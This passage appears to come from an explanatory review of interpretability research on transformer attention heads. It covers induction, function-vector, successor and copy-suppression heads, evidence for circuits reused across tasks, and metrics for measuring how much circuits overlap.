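| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words would give about 0.20, so removing the strongest heads eliminated most of what the model had learned from the walk. Accuracy still rose slowly as the walk got longer when the 32 induction heads were removed, which suggests that weaker heads serve some of the same function. Removing the previous-token heads stopped accuracy from rising with the length of the walk.

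The map-like arrangement may be a side effect of the circuit. Previous-token heads add information about each word's predecessor, which in this task is always a neighbour on the grid. In a simple simulation, adding the average of its neighbours to each of 16 random vectors produced a recognizable grid. Removing previous-token heads from the real model disrupted the grid, whereas removing induction heads lowered the model's accuracy but left the grid intact.

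This is good causal evidence that a fairly large model relies on induction circuits when copying is enough to solve the task. The grid words are unrelated, so the model can hardly have memorized their order. But every copied pair is valid in this task by design, which is true of few tasks that people give to language models.

### Learning a task from examples

"In-context learning" also has a narrower meaning, which researchers call few-shot learning. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", a model can answer "dry". That word appears nowhere in the prompt, so an induction head that copies exact tokens can't supply it.

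Todd and colleagues and, separately, Hendel and colleagues proposed another mechanism for in-context learning. Averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts that contain examples of opposites produces a function vector. Adding that vector to the model's activations on a new prompt makes the model produce opposites without any examples. Heads that carry such vectors are called function-vector heads.

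Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they scrambled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They compared the top 2 percent of heads on this score with the top 2 percent on the induction score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five.

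The two scores are nevertheless correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing induction heads would therefore also remove some heads that carry function vectors. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations, sparing the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa.

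In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a great deal. In the 70-million-weight model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though their lead shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both few-shot accuracy and better prediction of late tokens.

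The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot prompts but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. They reduced this bias by selecting the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and running the ablations on 19 others. This also provides evidence that the heads are general, because if each task had its own heads, removing those selected on one set of tasks should have done little harm on another.

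### Can models learn tasks without learning to copy?

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that turned into induction heads. They suggest that learning induction may help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

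Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens of text, one of them with much less incentive to copy. For that model, they left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair in the same context. These tokens stayed in the model's input.

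Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80 percent, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Yet it learned tasks whose answers were not in the prompt about as early in training as the ordinary model did. It did better than the ordinary model on 13 of the 22 tasks where the two differed significantly. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, it did better on 26 of 28.

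*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives accuracies for individual tasks that show how copying can inflate few-shot scores. In classifying sentiment, where the answer is one of a few labels that usually appear among the examples, the ordinary model scored 64 percent and the other model 16 percent. In naming a country's capital, the ordinary model scored only 30 percent and the other 42 percent.

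Function-vector heads still developed in the model trained without credit for copying, and they mattered for its few-shot performance. Strong induction heads therefore probably don't have to form first. But the training didn't eliminate copying, and weak copying may be enough to help other heads develop.

Other experiments suggest that different tasks produce different mechanisms. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports that a model trained on copying developed clear induction heads, but a model trained on linear regression did not. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained models to infer a task from examples and found several phases of learning, each with its own circuit. Induction heads are general in that they work on almost any tokens, but this does not make them the basis of everything a model learns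 from its context.

### Copying whole words and abstract patterns

Copying one token at a time works poorly for translation, because a word and its translation may contain different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words or names in four models with about seven or eight billion weights each.

Feucht and colleagues used the fact that a word such as "waxwing" can consist of several tokens, here "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word appears a second time, a head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w", while a head that copies the whole word should already raise the probability of "ax", the token after next. The researchers ran the model on a repeated text that ended in a word like this, took each head's output from just before the word, and inserted it into a run without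 the earlier copy to see whether the word's second token became more likely.

Feucht and colleagues call the heads that passed this test concept induction heads. Most of them were not among the heads that copied single random tokens. They tend to attend to the last token of a word, where models usually gather information about the whole word. When the researchers used random tokens instead of words, the largest effect on the token after next was at most a third as large.

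Ablations showed a similar division. In Llama-2-7b, removing the heads that copy single tokens left the model unable to repeat nonsense but still able to translate words and supply synonyms. Removing concept induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not exact copying. The model could repeat ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because it had another way to do so. Two of the other models gave similar results, but in Pythia the effect of removing the token-copying heads was less clear.

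Without its 32 strongest token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, keeping the meaning but changing the word order and dropping a phrase. Llama-3-8b, treated the same way, rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Concept induction heads seem to carry meaning separately from language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a run translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Translation appears to combine two operations, retrieving a meaning and setting the task, and other tasks could use either.

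Some heads may work on patterns even more abstract than word meanings. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel studied prompts in which models apply an abstract rule to arbitrary tokens. She traced a circuit with stages for abstraction, induction and retrieval in three families of models. Activations from the induction stage still worked when she transferred them between prompts that had no tokens in common, so what those heads pass on can't be tied to particular words. Transferring activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17 to 88 percent.

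### Successor heads and copy suppression

Predicting the "3" at the start of the last line of the travel plan takes more than copying, since the plan contains only the "2" before it. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) identified attention heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one. The same head can turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and increment numbers and months.

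Gould and colleagues found that these heads use some shared structure across items. A head that stored a separate successor for each item would instead be a collection of narrow skills. The heads rely on a set of features that represent numbers modulo 10, roughly their last digits, and similar features appear in models of different architectures and sizes. This explains how a head could treat 12 and 42 alike. Days of the week have no last digit, though, so finding the next day must at some stage depend on knowledge of that series.

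Other heads suppress copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of a token if earlier layers already favour it and it has appeared in the text. This mechanism also works regardless of which token is involved. It can correct the kind of mistake that made models worse at "Mrs Potter", where the earlier text pointed to the wrong name.

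Suppression heads can also complicate ablation experiments. McDougall and colleagues link copy suppression to backup behaviour, in which later heads compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one. If removing a copying head also stops a later head from suppressing the copied word, the word's probability will fall less than expected and the copying head will look less important than it was.

### How much text these heads affect

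Examples from many kinds of text show that a mechanism is broad, but not that a model uses it often. For copying, the most useful figure comes from Sahin and colleagues, who found that 31.7 percent of tokens in the Pile, a large and varied collection of training text, completed a pair that had already appeared in the same context. When they also counted pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space, the share rose to 52.5 percent, though this looser rule probably includes many tokens that copying would not help with.

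With the exponent measured on Pythia, the quantization model implies that a language model uses its most common quantum on about 8 percent of tokens, whereas copying could help on four times as many.

But 31.7 percent measures how often induction heads could be used, and they may actually be used much less often. In "of the" or "United States", a model can predict the second word from general knowledge of English, so copying may improve the prediction very little. The earlier text may also contain several different continuations of the same token, only one of which is right. Even a true frequency well above 8 percent would not refute the power law, since the most common items often fit power laws badly, as "the" did in *Tom Sawyer*.

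The effect on the loss provides a second estimate. Models predict late tokens better than early ones, and the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues observed increased this advantage by at least a third of a bit per token. In small models without MLP blocks, ablations indicate that induction heads account for nearly all of the advantage. The imagined mechanism for the geography of Palau lowered the average loss by half a millionth of a bit. The gap is enormous, although the first figure compares positions in a text and the second is an average over all tokens.

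When Sahin and colleagues considered only tokens that exact copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared. The ordinary model gradually got better at using context, and ended up no better than the model trained without credit for copying. Exact copying seems to explain the abrupt change but not the other gains models make from context.

There is less evidence about how often the other heads are useful. Gould and colleagues found that successor heads help lower the loss on examples of succession in training data, but this does not show how common such examples are. The experiments on function-vector and concept induction heads used specially constructed prompts, so they show that these heads contribute to a range of tasks, but not how often they do so in ordinary text. To measure this directly, researchers could remove a head, run the model on a random sample of text, and count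 the tokens whose loss increased. This would underestimate the head's use if other heads compensated for its removal.

### When one head does several things

Researchers usually name a head after the test that identified it, but the head may do many things that the test does not detect. Gould and colleagues report that successor heads also perform other tasks. In Llama-2-7b, one of the strongest token-copying heads also attends to the ends of words, as concept induction heads do. If heads often have several unrelated functions, finding the same head active in many contexts does not show that it performs one general operation in all of them.

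Olsson and colleagues argue that apparently different functions can be versions of the same one. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that copied random sequences and also helped to translate between English, French and German. At each word, it attended to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation came next. Another head worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination.

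All of these cases fit a looser version of the induction rule, in which the head finds something similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what followed it. Exact copying would then be a special case. This is plausible, but the researchers hand-picked these heads from a model in which they could not trace the full circuit. The translation head also scored only 0.20 on their copying test, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally.

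Yin and Steinhardt consider the same objection for function-vector heads. Heads that seem to change from induction to function vectors during training might perform both operations, and their induction scores might fall only because their attention is divided. They reply that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still seriously harms few-shot learning. This shows that the function-vector mechanism doesn't need induction in the same head, though any of these heads may still have more than one function.

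An attention pattern alone can also be misleading, because a head can attend as an induction head does but have the opposite effect on the prediction. In Sahin and colleagues' model, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, as did two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

The best answer to the objection is to study what a head does across ordinary text, without choosing a task in advance. McDougall and colleagues did this for their copy-suppression head and concluded that it has one main role throughout the model's training data. Copy suppression also explained why earlier studies of narrow tasks had found the same head making the right answer less likely, which had looked like a quirk of each task.

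## The case for reuse: the same circuit serving different tasks

An attention head may perform the same operation throughout ordinary text but work with different heads in different tasks. For example, induction heads could feed one set of heads when a model repeats a surname and an unrelated set when it answers a question. The case for general mechanisms would be stronger if whole circuits recurred across tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for such reuse in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads, by comparing its circuits for two tasks that have little in common on the surface.

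### Names and colours

One of the tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model completes a text such as:

> Ingrid and Tomas met at the airport. Tomas handed the tickets to

GPT-2 Medium always prefers the right name in the indirect object identification task. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2022, and Merullo and colleagues later found largely the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium.

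The other task, Colored Objects, asks about a list:

> On the table there are a green cup, a red ball and a brown leash. What color is the ball?

Each prompt begins with a similar question and its answer, to show the kind of answer expected. GPT-2 Medium always outputs one of the three colours in the list, but it is correct only 49.6 percent of the time.

Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits by path patching, a form of activation patching in which the change to a head's output reaches only one chosen later part of the model. They first found the heads that directly affect the answer, then the heads that affect those, and so on back through the layers.

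Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to select an earlier token to copy:

| Heads | Role in the name task | Role in the colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Detect that "Tomas" appears twice | Detect that "ball" appears twice |
| Inhibition heads | Steer the mover heads away from "Tomas" | Active, but of no use |
| Content gatherer heads | None | Steer the mover heads towards the ball's colour |
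| Mover heads | Copy "Ingrid" | Copy "red" |
| Negative mover head | Lowers the probability of "Tomas" | Almost inactive |

The circuits differ mainly in how they use the repeated word, which is the wrong answer in the name task but leads to the right one in the colour task. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about the same as choosing randomly among three colours.

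When the researchers counted only the most important 2 percent of attention heads at each stage, 32 heads belonged to at least one of the two circuits, and 25 of these (78 percent) belonged to both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads. The circuits for two less similar tasks overlapped far less with these two. The 78 percent covers only attention heads, because the researchers did not trace paths through the MLP blocks for the first two tasks.

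### Making one circuit behave like the other

In the colour task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours instead of concentrating on the two wrong ones. If their operation is general, making them attend to the wrong colours should make the mover heads attend less to those colours, just as they attend less to a repeated name. Merullo and colleagues tested this by forcing the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

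| Heads redirected | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change caused no new mistakes. The mover heads, which the researchers had not changed, attended less to the wrong colours and slightly more to the right one, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

The intervention result is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78 percent overlap, since a shared head could matter to each task for a different reason. The intervention tested a prediction, drawn entirely from the name task, about how one group of heads would respond to another, and the prediction held on the colour task.

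The final accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to redirect the heads, and so were in effect supplying the answer. The negative mover head lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, so its share of the improvement was almost guaranteed. The mover heads' response is more informative because it shows that the connection between inhibition and copying works for more than names.

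It also shows that a model can have a general mechanism and fail to use it. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object the question concerns reaches the end of the prompt too late for the inhibition heads in the middle layers to use it. If so, a larger model might do better on a task without learning a new operation, because its existing heads get the right input in time.

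In larger versions of GPT-2, the two tasks shared fewer of their most important heads. Of the ten heads that most directly affected the answer in each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten heads from the name task in GPT-2 XL acted as mover or negative mover heads in both tasks. A large model may have many copying heads and use different ones for different tasks, which could count as one mechanism or several depending on how "mechanism" is defined.

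### Counting in numerals, words and months

The name and colour tasks both require copying from the prompt, but *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compared tasks in which the answer is not in the prompt. GPT-2 Small had to continue sequences of numerals, number words or months, with other words in between. For example, in one prompt three people were born in February, March and April, and the model had to supply "May" for the fourth.

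To find each circuit, they removed heads and MLP blocks one at a time, and put a part back if performance fell below 80 percent of the full model's. They measured performance by how much more strongly the model favoured the right item than the last one it had read. Removing any one of four heads from the circuits reduced performance on all three tasks, by between 28 and 79 percent. One of the four seems to detect repeated tokens of any kind and also belongs to the circuit for indirect objects. The other three appear to work in order:

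1. A head in an early layer links neighbouring members of a sequence. It responds to months in order but not to numerals in a random order.
2. A later head carries information about the sequence to the last token, giving more weight to recent members.
3. A successor head attends to the most recent member and promotes what comes next.

Given a numeral or number word, the successor head usually promotes the next one, but given "February", it promotes "third", which is March's position in the year. It promoted the next month's position for only about one in three months, but no other head in the model did so. This suggests that the head works with positions in a series, and that another part of the model turns the position back into a month.

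That part may be the MLP block in the same layer. For most prompts, the right answer became the model's leading candidate only after this block, and removing the block reduced performance on every task by more than 90 percent. The block could still use separate neurons for months and for numbers, which would fit the intermediate picture of general heads and a specialised last step.

Lan and colleagues also tested each circuit on the other tasks, with the rest of the model disabled. The table gives performance as a percentage of the full model's.

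| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81 | 48 | 114 |
| Number words | 87 | 81 | 104 |
| Months | 44 | 32 | 80 |
| Indirect objects | −7 | −16 | −9 |

The sharing is lopsided. The number-word circuit contains all but one of the numeral circuit's heads and continues numerals just as well. But the numeral circuit achieves only about half of the full model's performance on number words, so number words seem to need extra parts. The months circuit does poorly on both of the other tasks. All three are much better at continuing sequences than the circuit for indirect objects, which favours the wrong answer on these tasks.

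Lan and colleagues found similar heads in Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and tested whether they also mattered for arithmetic. Each of the three sequence circuits contained between 80 and 90 heads. Removing all the heads in any one circuit made the model fail at least 92 percent of the two-digit additions and subtractions it had been getting right. Removing 100 random heads made it fail 33 percent of the additions and 20 percent of the subtractions.

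This comparison may overstate the evidence for a shared circuit. The researchers chose the 80 to 90 heads for their importance, so removing them might damage the model's performance on almost any task, including ones unrelated to numbers. In a more selective test, they removed only the three most important heads and asked questions such as what month it will be in a given number of months. This spoiled 37 percent of the answers, compared with 13 percent when they removed three random heads. The three heads seem to contribute to calendar arithmetic, but removing them left most answers intact.

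### Prompts on which the circuit should fail

If models had a separate skill for every kind of prompt, a slight change in wording might bring a different circuit into play. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with a change that should defeat the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small:

> Ingrid and Tomas met at the airport. Ingrid was late. Tomas handed the tickets to

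According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit finds the name that appears twice and suppresses it. This rule can't determine the answer when both names appear twice, but GPT-2 Small still favours the right name on such prompts, giving it about 89 percent of the two names' combined probability.

Nainani and colleagues first ran the original circuit by itself on the new prompts. It favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. When they added a third mention of the right name, the full model's preference weakened but the circuit's did not.

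The circuit's apparent success was a side effect of isolating it. To test a circuit alone, researchers disable every connection outside it. In the original prompts, only the wrong name is repeated, so the circuit includes a path from the second "Tomas" to the heads that detect duplicates but none from a second "Ingrid". In isolation, those heads could detect only the repetition of the wrong name, and the inhibition heads always suppressed that name. The full model keeps the other connections, so its heads are not limited in this way.

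This is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that runs one task's circuit on another task, including those in the sequence table above. Disabling the rest of the model can remove misleading as well as useful information. For instance, the numeral circuit scored 114 percent on months, which can't mean that it contains more of the months mechanism than the whole model does.

Nainani and colleagues then traced new circuits for the changed prompts. Each kept all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original circuit, adding 10 connections when the right name appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times. The new connections run from the extra mentions of the right name to the heads that detect duplicates. By the researchers' measure, the connections overlapped with the original ones by 92 percent in the first case and 85 percent in the second. The new circuits reproduced just over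 three quarters of the full model's preference for the right name.

Both names now reach the inhibition heads, so the model needs some way to select which one to suppress. Some of these heads favour suppressing the wrong name even in the full model, which helps to explain why it usually gets the answer right. The model also does better when the right name comes first, and one previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name came first. It remains unclear how this produces the right answer.

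Complete reuse of the heads rules out the extreme narrow-skills view that each form of a question has its own circuit. It is weaker evidence against moderate versions, since a single narrow skill for tracking who gave what to whom could cover all of these prompts.

### Combining circuits for editing strings

If skills are combinations of shared parts, we should be able to build a circuit for one task out of circuits for others. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried this with ten operations on strings of symbols. Some of the operations are clearly related. "Copy" leaves A B C unchanged, "echo" turns it into A B C C, and "repeat" turns it into A B C A B C. Others reverse the string, swap its ends, or join two strings.

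They trained a transformer with about 58 million weights to perform all ten, alone and in combination. To find each circuit, they attached an adjustable switch to every neuron-level output of the attention and MLP layers. Switching an output off fixed it at its average value for the task. They then held the model's weights fixed and trained the switches to reproduce the full model's answers with as few outputs on as possible. They checked the method on small networks built by hand to perform four of the operations, and it recovered every neuron correctly.

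The circuits for "echo", "repeat" and "swap" could also copy strings accurately, which makes sense because each of those operations involves copying most or all of the string. The circuits for "reverse" and "shift", which change the position of every symbol, were less useful for copying. Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits using set operations, which merge or compare the circuits' lists of parts. Some of the combined circuits performed operations that the original circuits could not.

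This is direct evidence that a transformer can build abilities from reusable parts, and it is finer-grained than counts of shared heads. But the setting strongly encourages reuse. The researchers used an existing data set designed around combinations of operations, with only about 83,000 training examples. A model trained on ordinary text faces a much wider range of tasks, many of which have no obvious parts in common.

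### Features that serve several contexts

Heads and neurons may each do several things, so a shared feature can be better evidence of a shared operation than a shared head or neuron. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a substitute network with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLP layers. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features affect one another and the output. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by changing features in the original model.

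In one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a route from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and another from the word "capital" to features that promote the names of capitals. Together they led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The features that promote the names of capitals therefore also worked for a state that the prompt had not mentioned.

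Some replacements had to be applied more strongly to change the answer, and in those cases the new place was not a U.S. state. This suggests the route is somewhat specialised. The graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas, so a general procedure and a narrow association can evidently contribute to the same answer.

The clearest examples of reuse come from addition. Some features respond to particular pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 9 in 36 + 59, and promote answers that end in the matching digit, here 5. Lindsey and colleagues found that these features are also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a journal citation in which the year depends on the volume number. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36, so the last digits are again 6 and 9. The model uses the same feature in quite different texts,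 even though a feature for one pair of digits looks like an entry in a long table of narrow rules.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes some features specific to one language, mostly near the input and output, and others shared by several languages, mostly in the middle layers. Haiku had more of the shared features than smaller models did.

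Experiments on prompts asking for the opposite of a word support the idea that a model uses the same circuit in different languages. Researchers replaced features inside the model to make it give a synonym instead of an opposite. They could also change the word, such as from "small" to "hot", or the language of the answer. To get a synonym, they had to activate the synonym features at about four times their usual strength, and this factor was similar in every language. If each language had its own mechanism for opposites, we would have no particular reason to expect the same replacement to work equally well in all of them.

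Lindsey and colleagues call these examples "existence proofs" and say that their selection is undoubtedly biased. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The results show that a model used by the public reuses some features across very different texts, but they don't show how much of the model's computation depends on those features.

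The method also holds attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model. It can show what a feature contributes once attention has moved the information, but not why a head attended to one token instead of another. Induction heads are general because of how they choose which token to attend to, so the graphs may miss a good deal of reuse among heads.

### From counting symbols to weighing reports

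Most of these comparisons begin with tasks that researchers expected to be similar. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) instead asked whether attention heads found using meaningless symbols would also matter for questions in ordinary language. Their main model was Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads.

Each symbolic prompt contained either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, followed by 50 As and a cue for an answer. There was no right answer. The researchers measured how much swapping the counts shifted the model's preference between two answer words, such as "yes" and "no". They then searched for small sets of heads that accounted for the shift. Removing the heads had to reduce the shift, and inserting their average outputs from the opposite kind of prompt had to reproduce it.

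The test in ordinary language gave the model 16 reports about something that could be in one of two states, such as open or closed. The task was to determine whether more reports supported one state than the other. Half of the reports were negative, like "the item is not closed", and each state was mentioned equally often, so counting the words "open" and "closed" did not help. The model was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

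Removing eight heads chosen only on symbolic yes/no prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for eight random heads from the same layers and 15.2 points for eight heads chosen on the reports themselves. Li and colleagues also compared how the two chosen sets affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no", using the same two tests. After subtracting the effect of random heads, the symbolic set's effect was 55.5% as large as that of the set chosen on reports.

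A larger version of the experiment gave similar results in three models, with losses of 4.9 to 8.6 points. But the researchers chose the heads in only one run per model and give no confidence intervals for these averages. The transfer from symbols to reports appears to be real but partial.

It is unclear what transfers, because both tasks end in "yes" or "no". The eight heads might help to weigh evidence, whether it consists of letters or reports, or they might only turn a decision made elsewhere into one of the two words. Removing them would lower accuracy in either case, and Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which is true.

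Some of their other findings suggest that the answer words matter. On the symbolic prompts, removing heads they had chosen for the answers "various" and "successful" eliminated 77 percent of the shift between "yes" and "no", but only 38 percent of the shift between "cat" and "dog". Removing heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" eliminated 64 percent of that second shift. Much of the original set's effect therefore depended on the answer words.

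Even 38 percent is several times the effect of random heads, so the set must do something that isn't tied to one pair of words. These heads could carry out a general step for choosing between two answers without helping to weigh the evidence. A more decisive experiment would be to select heads using symbolic prompts with "cat" and "dog" as the answers, then remove them while the model answers yes/no questions about the reports.

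## How sharing between circuits is measured

Merullo and colleagues counted the heads that two circuits shared. Lan and colleagues ran each task on the other tasks' circuits. Li, Khargonekar and Shen removed heads chosen on one task and tested the model on another. These methods can give different results for the same pair of tasks, because each detects some kinds of sharing and misses others.

### Counting shared parts

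The simplest measure is Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union. If A and B are the sets of parts in two circuits, it is the number of parts in both divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the circuits for two tasks contain 40 components each and share 28. Together they contain 40 + 40 − 28 = 52 different components, so the overlap is 28/52, or 54 percent. Merullo and colleagues applied the same measure to attention heads and reported an overlap of 78 percent for the name and colour tasks.

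Jaccard overlap is low whenever two circuits differ greatly in size. If a circuit of 10 components lies inside a circuit of 40, their overlap is only 0.25. In such cases it helps to report the shared components as a percentage of each circuit, which here is 100 percent of the smaller and 25 percent of the larger.

Researchers apply the formula either to a circuit's components (nodes) or to the connections between them (edges). Edge overlap is the stricter measure because two circuits can use the same components but connect them differently. For example, an induction head that feeds different heads in two tasks counts as a shared node, but its outgoing connections count as different edges. Even a shared edge can carry different information in each task, since superposition allows one connection to carry many unrelated features.

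### Running a task on another task's circuit

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compute it with activation patching. They run the model on a prompt from task A, but replace the value of every connection outside task B's circuit with its value on an altered prompt that has a different correct answer.

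The score is

F(A, B) = (m_B − m_altered) / (m_original − m_altered)

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, and m_B is that preference in the patched run. If the preference is 3 on the original prompt, −1 on the altered one and 2 with only B's circuit intact, the score is 3/4, or 0.75.

Task A's own circuit seldom scores exactly 1 on A, so Kisako and colleagues also divide the score of B's circuit on A by F(A, A), the score of A's own circuit. If A's circuit scores 0.80 and B's scores 0.75, B's does 94 percent as well. They warn that small denominators inflate these ratios. If A's circuit scored 0.10 and B's scored 0.08, B's would appear to do 80 percent as well, though neither circuit works. The result also depends on circuit size, because a circuit that contains most of the model can perform almost any task. They therefore repeat the comparison with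 the top 2.5 percent of connections, the top 5 percent, and the smallest set that scores above 0.85 on its own task.

A high score shows that B's circuit is sufficient for task A under these artificial conditions, but not that the model normally uses those parts for A. Nainani and colleagues found that isolating a circuit can cut off misleading information and make the circuit look better than it is. The score can also differ when A's circuit is tested on task B instead, as it did for numerals and number words in Lan and colleagues' study.

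Many studies also complicate the measurement by keeping all the outgoing connections of a selected component, including those the search did not select. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, evaluated the same sets of connections with and without the extra ones. Keeping the extra connections raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest of their five models and by 85 points in the largest.

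### Removing another task's circuit

Cross-task ablation tests whether a task needs another task's circuit. Let d(A, B) be the fraction of the model's performance on task A that it loses when researchers remove B's circuit. The specificity gap is

d(A, A) − d(A, B)

If removing A's own circuit destroys 90 percent of performance on A and removing B's destroys 30 percent, the gap is 0.60, so A seems to depend heavily on parts that B's circuit lacks. If removing B's circuit destroys 85 percent instead, the gap is only 0.05.

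A small gap may mean that the two tasks share an operation, or that B's circuit includes something every task needs, such as an early MLP block that processes each word. Removing 40 random components is a weak check for the second possibility, because a random set will often miss that block. Removing the circuit of a third, unrelated task is a better check. If that damages A just as much, the small gap is little evidence of a link specific to A and B.

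A large gap can also be misleading if backup heads take over when B's circuit is missing. A part can then be important without being necessary, and tests of sufficiency and necessity will give different results.

### The shared core and the exclusive parts

Researchers can also split two circuits into a shared core and the parts exclusive to each. In the example, the core has 28 components and each circuit has 12 exclusive ones. If the core alone performs both tasks well, the exclusive parts matter little. If it doesn't, researchers can add A's 12 exclusive components to the core and see which task improves. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the ratio of the two improvements transfer efficiency:

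TE = improvement on the other task / improvement on the circuit's own task

With more than two tasks, the numerator is an average over the other tasks. A ratio near 0 indicates that the exclusive parts do something specific to their own task, while a ratio near 1 indicates that they help both tasks about equally, even though they appear in only one circuit. The ratio is unreliable if the improvement on the circuit's own task is very small, and it does not measure whether the added parts do the same thing in both tasks.

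### What to compare an overlap with

An overlap of 0.54 could be high or low. The table shows how chance and common parts affect the example.

| Comparison | Shared | In at least one | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two circuits | 28 | 52 | 0.54 |
| Two random sets of 40 from 400 | 4 | 76 | 0.05 |
| The two circuits without 20 common parts | 8 | 32 | 0.25 |
| Two random sets of 20 from the other 380 | 1 | 39 | 0.03 |

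Two random sets of sizes a and b from N components share ab/N components on average, which is 40 × 40/400 = 4 in the example. The actual overlap of 0.54 is about ten times the overlap expected by chance. But chance overlap rises quickly with circuit size, and two random sets of 280 components would also have an overlap of 0.54.

The third row shows a hypothetical case in which 20 of the 28 shared components appear in the circuits of every task the researchers have studied. Without those 20, the overlap falls to 8/32, or 0.25, which is still well above chance but less than half the original figure.

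Whether to remove the common parts depends on what they do. Some may be routine machinery that is uninformative about the two tasks. But the general-mechanisms picture predicts mechanisms that serve every task, so removing them would discard the evidence for that picture. It is safest to report both figures and then find out what the common parts do.

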